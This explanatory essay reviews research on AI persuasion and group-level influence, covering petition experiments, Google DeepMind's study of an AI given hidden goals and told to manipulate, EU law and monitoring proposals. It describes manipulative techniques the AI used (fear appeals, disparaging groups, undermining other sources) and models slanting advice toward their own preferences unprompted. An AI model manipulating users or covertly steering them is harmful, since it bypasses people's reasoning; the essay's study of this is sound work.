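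Most AI persuasion studies measure only opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments, run partly by AISI researchers, that also measured what people did. The experiments included 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions. This raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

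The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but other results also suggest that the effects are at most weakly related. Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An AI could therefore increase a petition's signatures, and perhaps a party's turnout, while barely changing average opinion, and a test that measured only opinions would miss this.

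Developers' own tests vary more. In OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test, contractors rated how persuasive the arguments seemed, but their ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's latest tests, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used no human participants and measured how far one language model could change another's opinion. The laboratory also developed a training method that reduced these changes by up to 62%, but the method doesn't make people harder to persuade.

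| Evaluation | What the researchers randomised | Main outcomes | Duration | Could participants influence one another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Individuals | Beliefs, petitions, use of bonus money | One session | No |
| AISI's three large experiments | Individuals | Agreement with political statements | One conversation, with some people surveyed again after a month | No |
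| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Individuals | Petition signatures, donations, attitudes | One conversation | No |
| OpenAI's r/ChangeMyView test | No trial of opinion change | Contractors' ratings of arguments | One reading | No |
| Liu and colleagues (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | No people | Change in another model's opinion | Simulated dialogue | No people took part |

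So the claim that evaluations measure only individual users is true of every test in the table. Even Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, which came much closer to ordinary use, randomised individuals. Researchers can still use such results to estimate the effect on a group, by multiplying the average effect by the number of people who will use the AI. That estimate leaves out whatever users pass on to others, including people who never use the AI. It also leaves out the broader kinds of persuasion that Linch considers, such as capturing a whole society's attention.

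### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate manipulation from other persuasion. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. Their nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

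Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. Another third had at least five exchanges with an AI that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy, but instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to an AI with the same kind of goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it.

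The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they invented most of the things at stake. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a non-profit that did not exist. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictitious supplements and could spend their bonus on a trial of one. At the end, the researchers told all participants the truth.

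The researchers counted people as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the view that the cards or the AI promoted. They counted people who were neutral or already leaned that way as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. The percentages below come from these counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
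|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
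| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make the differences look larger than they do in the table. The highest is 4.76, for strengthened views in finance when the AI was instructed to manipulate. The share of people whose views strengthened rose about threefold, from 17% to 49%, while the odds rose nearly fivefold, from 17:83 to 49:51. The differences in donations, requests for an adviser and health purchases could all be due to chance.

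The AI did worst in health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the AI repetitive on health. The cards were one-sided too, so the study measures what the AI adds to one-sided reading material, not its whole effect.

Using more manipulation did not reliably make the AI more influential. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal, yet both versions changed about the same number of minds. People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not vary each technique separately,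 so these correlations don't establish which ones work. Another language model counted the techniques, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict what a model will do in another.

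Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. Their measure of change makes small, widespread shifts especially hard to detect. Someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80 to count as strengthening their view. If opponents of a policy were spread evenly from 0 to 50, persuasion that raised everyone by one point would make only about 2% of them change sides. With a little over 500 people in each policy condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more in that outcome, so it could miss an effect large enough to decide a close election.

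The study also randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against each policy. This separates the AI's effect from the merits of one side, but the opposing effects would largely cancel out in the group's average opinion, as in Velez and colleagues' main experiment.

### An attempt to pass influence on

In *When LLMs Manipulate* (October 2026), Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues tried to measure what happens after the conversation with the AI. Each of 120 participants completed twelve tasks in which an AI gave advice, some of it neutral and some manipulative. The manipulative advice appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or altruism. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction, participants averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority and 0.22 for neutral advice.

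Participants then read and commented on anonymous excerpts in which earlier participants explained their decisions. The researchers mapped who had read whose excerpts and trained a model on this network to predict people's behaviour. They used the model to calculate an average "cross-influence" of 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that social connections amplified manipulation by 23%. They also measured how well the effects lasted after a day and a week, and found that those of appeals to authority faded most slowly.

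The question is reasonable, but the answer is weak. The participants came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, and they never talked to each other. The cross-influence score comes from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model relies on one person's data when predicting another's behaviour. Such weights usually have to add up to 1, so they can be well above zero even if nobody influenced anybody. The 23% figure compares connected participants with "isolated" ones, but the paper does not explain who the isolated participants were.

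Some of the statistics in Asif and colleagues' paper are also inconsistent. The correlation between manipulation intensity and people's vulnerability is 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. They report an effect size of 0.41 for the main comparison, but the test result printed beside it implies about 0.19.

A better version would randomly assign people to read excerpts written either by participants who had received manipulative advice or by participants who had received neutral advice. Any difference between the two sets of readers would be influence passed on by the participants. This design would need no model of the network and would cost little more than the original study.

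Costello and colleagues measured what people would post but not how those posts would affect readers, and Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each mix of people and AI agents. Nobody seems to have tested a realistic AI product on enough separate groups to measure how far its influence spreads.

### Company frameworks

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards they require. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. The revised framework limited tracking to severe harms that are, among other things, either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual shift in public opinion would be unlikely to qualify, even if it eventually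 became large.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be a likely result. The threshold covers large numbers of people, but the change has to happen over the course of their interactions with the model, and someone who reads a post that the model has edited does not interact with the model.

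### What EU law covers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to naming group-level influence. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The definition includes the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations. But the code is voluntary, and "strategic" fits a propaganda campaign better than a writing tool with an unintended slant.

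Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slants of this second kind mostly escape the EU's binding laws as well. The AI Act requires developers to document how they evaluated their models, but it is unclear whether they must test for models nudging users' texts in one direction. Developers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, which the researchers take to mean things like illegal, false or discriminatory content, so a post made slightly more enthusiastic about AI in schools would not count. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but "Improve my post" buttons are not intended for that. Its disclosure rule for AI-generated text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

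The Digital Services Act is more promising. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a slanted editing tool could have such effects, but doubt that a court would accept this without better evidence that the slant changes opinions or votes.

Their reading of the law may be too pessimistic. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes negative effects on society as a whole, and the DSA's wording on civic discourse is not limited to falsehoods. If their reading is too pessimistic, the main obstacle is the lack of causal evidence, which tests on isolated individuals cannot fully supply.

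Their statement that the AI Act is not yet in force is out of date. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including systems intended to influence elections, until December 2027 (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since 2023.

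Enforcement is uncertain even where the law is clear. According to a report cited by Tsirtsis and colleagues, all the platforms had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. Vetted researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data under the DSA since October 2025, when its detailed access rules took effect. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

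### Testing for slants and adding them up

The cheapest way to monitor group-level influence is to test AI systems for consistent slants, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with editing tools and Grok. Auditors don't need to recruit participants, and they can run the same posts through a tool thousands of times to detect a slant far too small to notice in a single post.

Persuasion evaluations need to test the task people use the AI for, because finding no slant in one task doesn't rule it out in another. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that all five models tested gave simulated users donation advice that matched the models' own preferences, without being told to. But those preferences did not consistently affect how well the models performed other tasks.

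Adding up the slants could reveal a problem that no company would find alone. Suppose ten tools each shift their readers' opinions by 0.3 points out of 100, and each reaches a different tenth of the population. Each company could truthfully report that its tool moves the national average by only 0.03 points. The combined shift would be 0.3 points if all ten pushed in the same direction, but typically about 0.1 if their directions were random. Models from different developers tend to have similar slants, so the larger figure is more realistic.

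A regulator would need usage figures from the companies to calculate this total, and it would leave out changes in views that don't come from a slant. In Grisold and Schneider's simulations, even an AI adviser instructed to be neutral changed the views of like-minded groups.

### Trials in communities and long-term holdouts

Trials that randomise whole communities, like Kuaishou's, would capture much of the spillover that evaluations of individuals miss, but might need hundreds of communities to detect a small shift in opinion. They also raise an ethical problem, because many people in a community would not have agreed to take part. If users found out, they might react as users did to the Zurich researchers' experiment. A company could avoid adding any new influence by testing a correction instead. If an audit found that an editing tool had a slant, the company could remove the slant in randomly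 chosen communities a few weeks before removing it everywhere else, and survey volunteers in both groups.

Researchers could keep a holdout group without the tool for a year or more to detect effects that build up too slowly to appear in a single conversation. In that time, though, even if whole communities are held out, their members may gradually pick up views from outsiders who use the tool, which would shrink the measured difference.

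### Simulations as a warning system

Researchers can use simulations to study events they couldn't ethically create, such as thousands of fake accounts entering a real election debate. Schroeder and colleagues propose putting AI agents into simulated social networks with connections, posting habits and ranking systems similar to those of real ones, then using the results to improve detectors. They think simulation may be the only reliable way to see how a swarm of these agents would behave, because defenders can't inspect an attacker's system.

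Simulations can be badly wrong about the size of an effect, however, as in the simulated rerun of Facebook's voting experiment. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar problem when language models played the human participants. When instructed to manipulate, the AI used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. When given only a goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8%. The simulation correctly showed that the AI was more manipulative when instructed to be, but it more than doubled both rates.

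This suggests using simulations to decide what to test on people, not to estimate how many people an AI would influence. Researchers could also require a simulation to reproduce the results of several known experiments, including ones that found no effect, before trusting it on a new question.

### Data access and an observatory

With access to platforms' data, outside researchers could see who received AI-edited posts and which accounts worked together, but not what people said in private or whether the posts changed their minds.

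Schroeder and colleagues also want an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profit organisations and international bodies instead of a single agency. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with reports from journalists and whistleblowers, and publish verified accounts of incidents, which regulators could use in their own investigations. An impartial international body could assess the evidence in serious cross-border cases.

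An observatory could detect a campaign that looks minor on each platform but large across all of them. It would be less useful against a slant in a popular writing tool, because there might never be an incident to report. To detect the slant, it would have to collect regular measurements of widely used AI systems as well as evidence of attacks.

### Privacy, false alarms and ordinary persuasion

Monitoring a population's opinions closely enough to detect a small shift could itself be a threat. A platform that inferred millions of users' politics from their posts would create a database that a government or a thief could misuse. EU law gives special protection to information about political opinions. Surveys of volunteers are safer but slower and more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues recommend limiting an observatory to narrowly defined data in a form that protects privacy, and letting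 vetted researchers analyse sensitive records in a controlled environment.

False alarms would be common if manipulation were rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 online communities for suspicious shifts in opinion, and an AI campaign has caused a shift in 20 of them. If the monitor catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other communities, it will raise 16 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Some of the false alarms would involve communities whose members had changed their minds for good reasons, perhaps because a local hospital had closed.

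Governments and campaigners could exploit such mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials might use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that people might discredit their opponents by calling them bots. Checks that every user is human could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity. The politicians who would write the rules are often among the main sources of misleading information.

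Schroeder and colleagues propose that monitors look for fake identities and hidden coordination instead of judging what people say, so that they don't have to decide which opinions are acceptable. This works for swarms of fake accounts but not for a slanted editing tool, whose users are real people posting under their own names. Detecting the tool's influence requires examining the content of their posts.

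An auditor can test an editing tool without taking sides by comparing each post with the version the tool returns and checking whether the writer's opinion was preserved. The test examines the company's product instead of its users, and it can use posts donated by volunteers. Chatbots are harder to judge because a user who asks what to think about a policy has not supplied an opinion to preserve. An auditor would have to decide what a fair answer looks like, and people who disagree about the policy will often disagree about that too.
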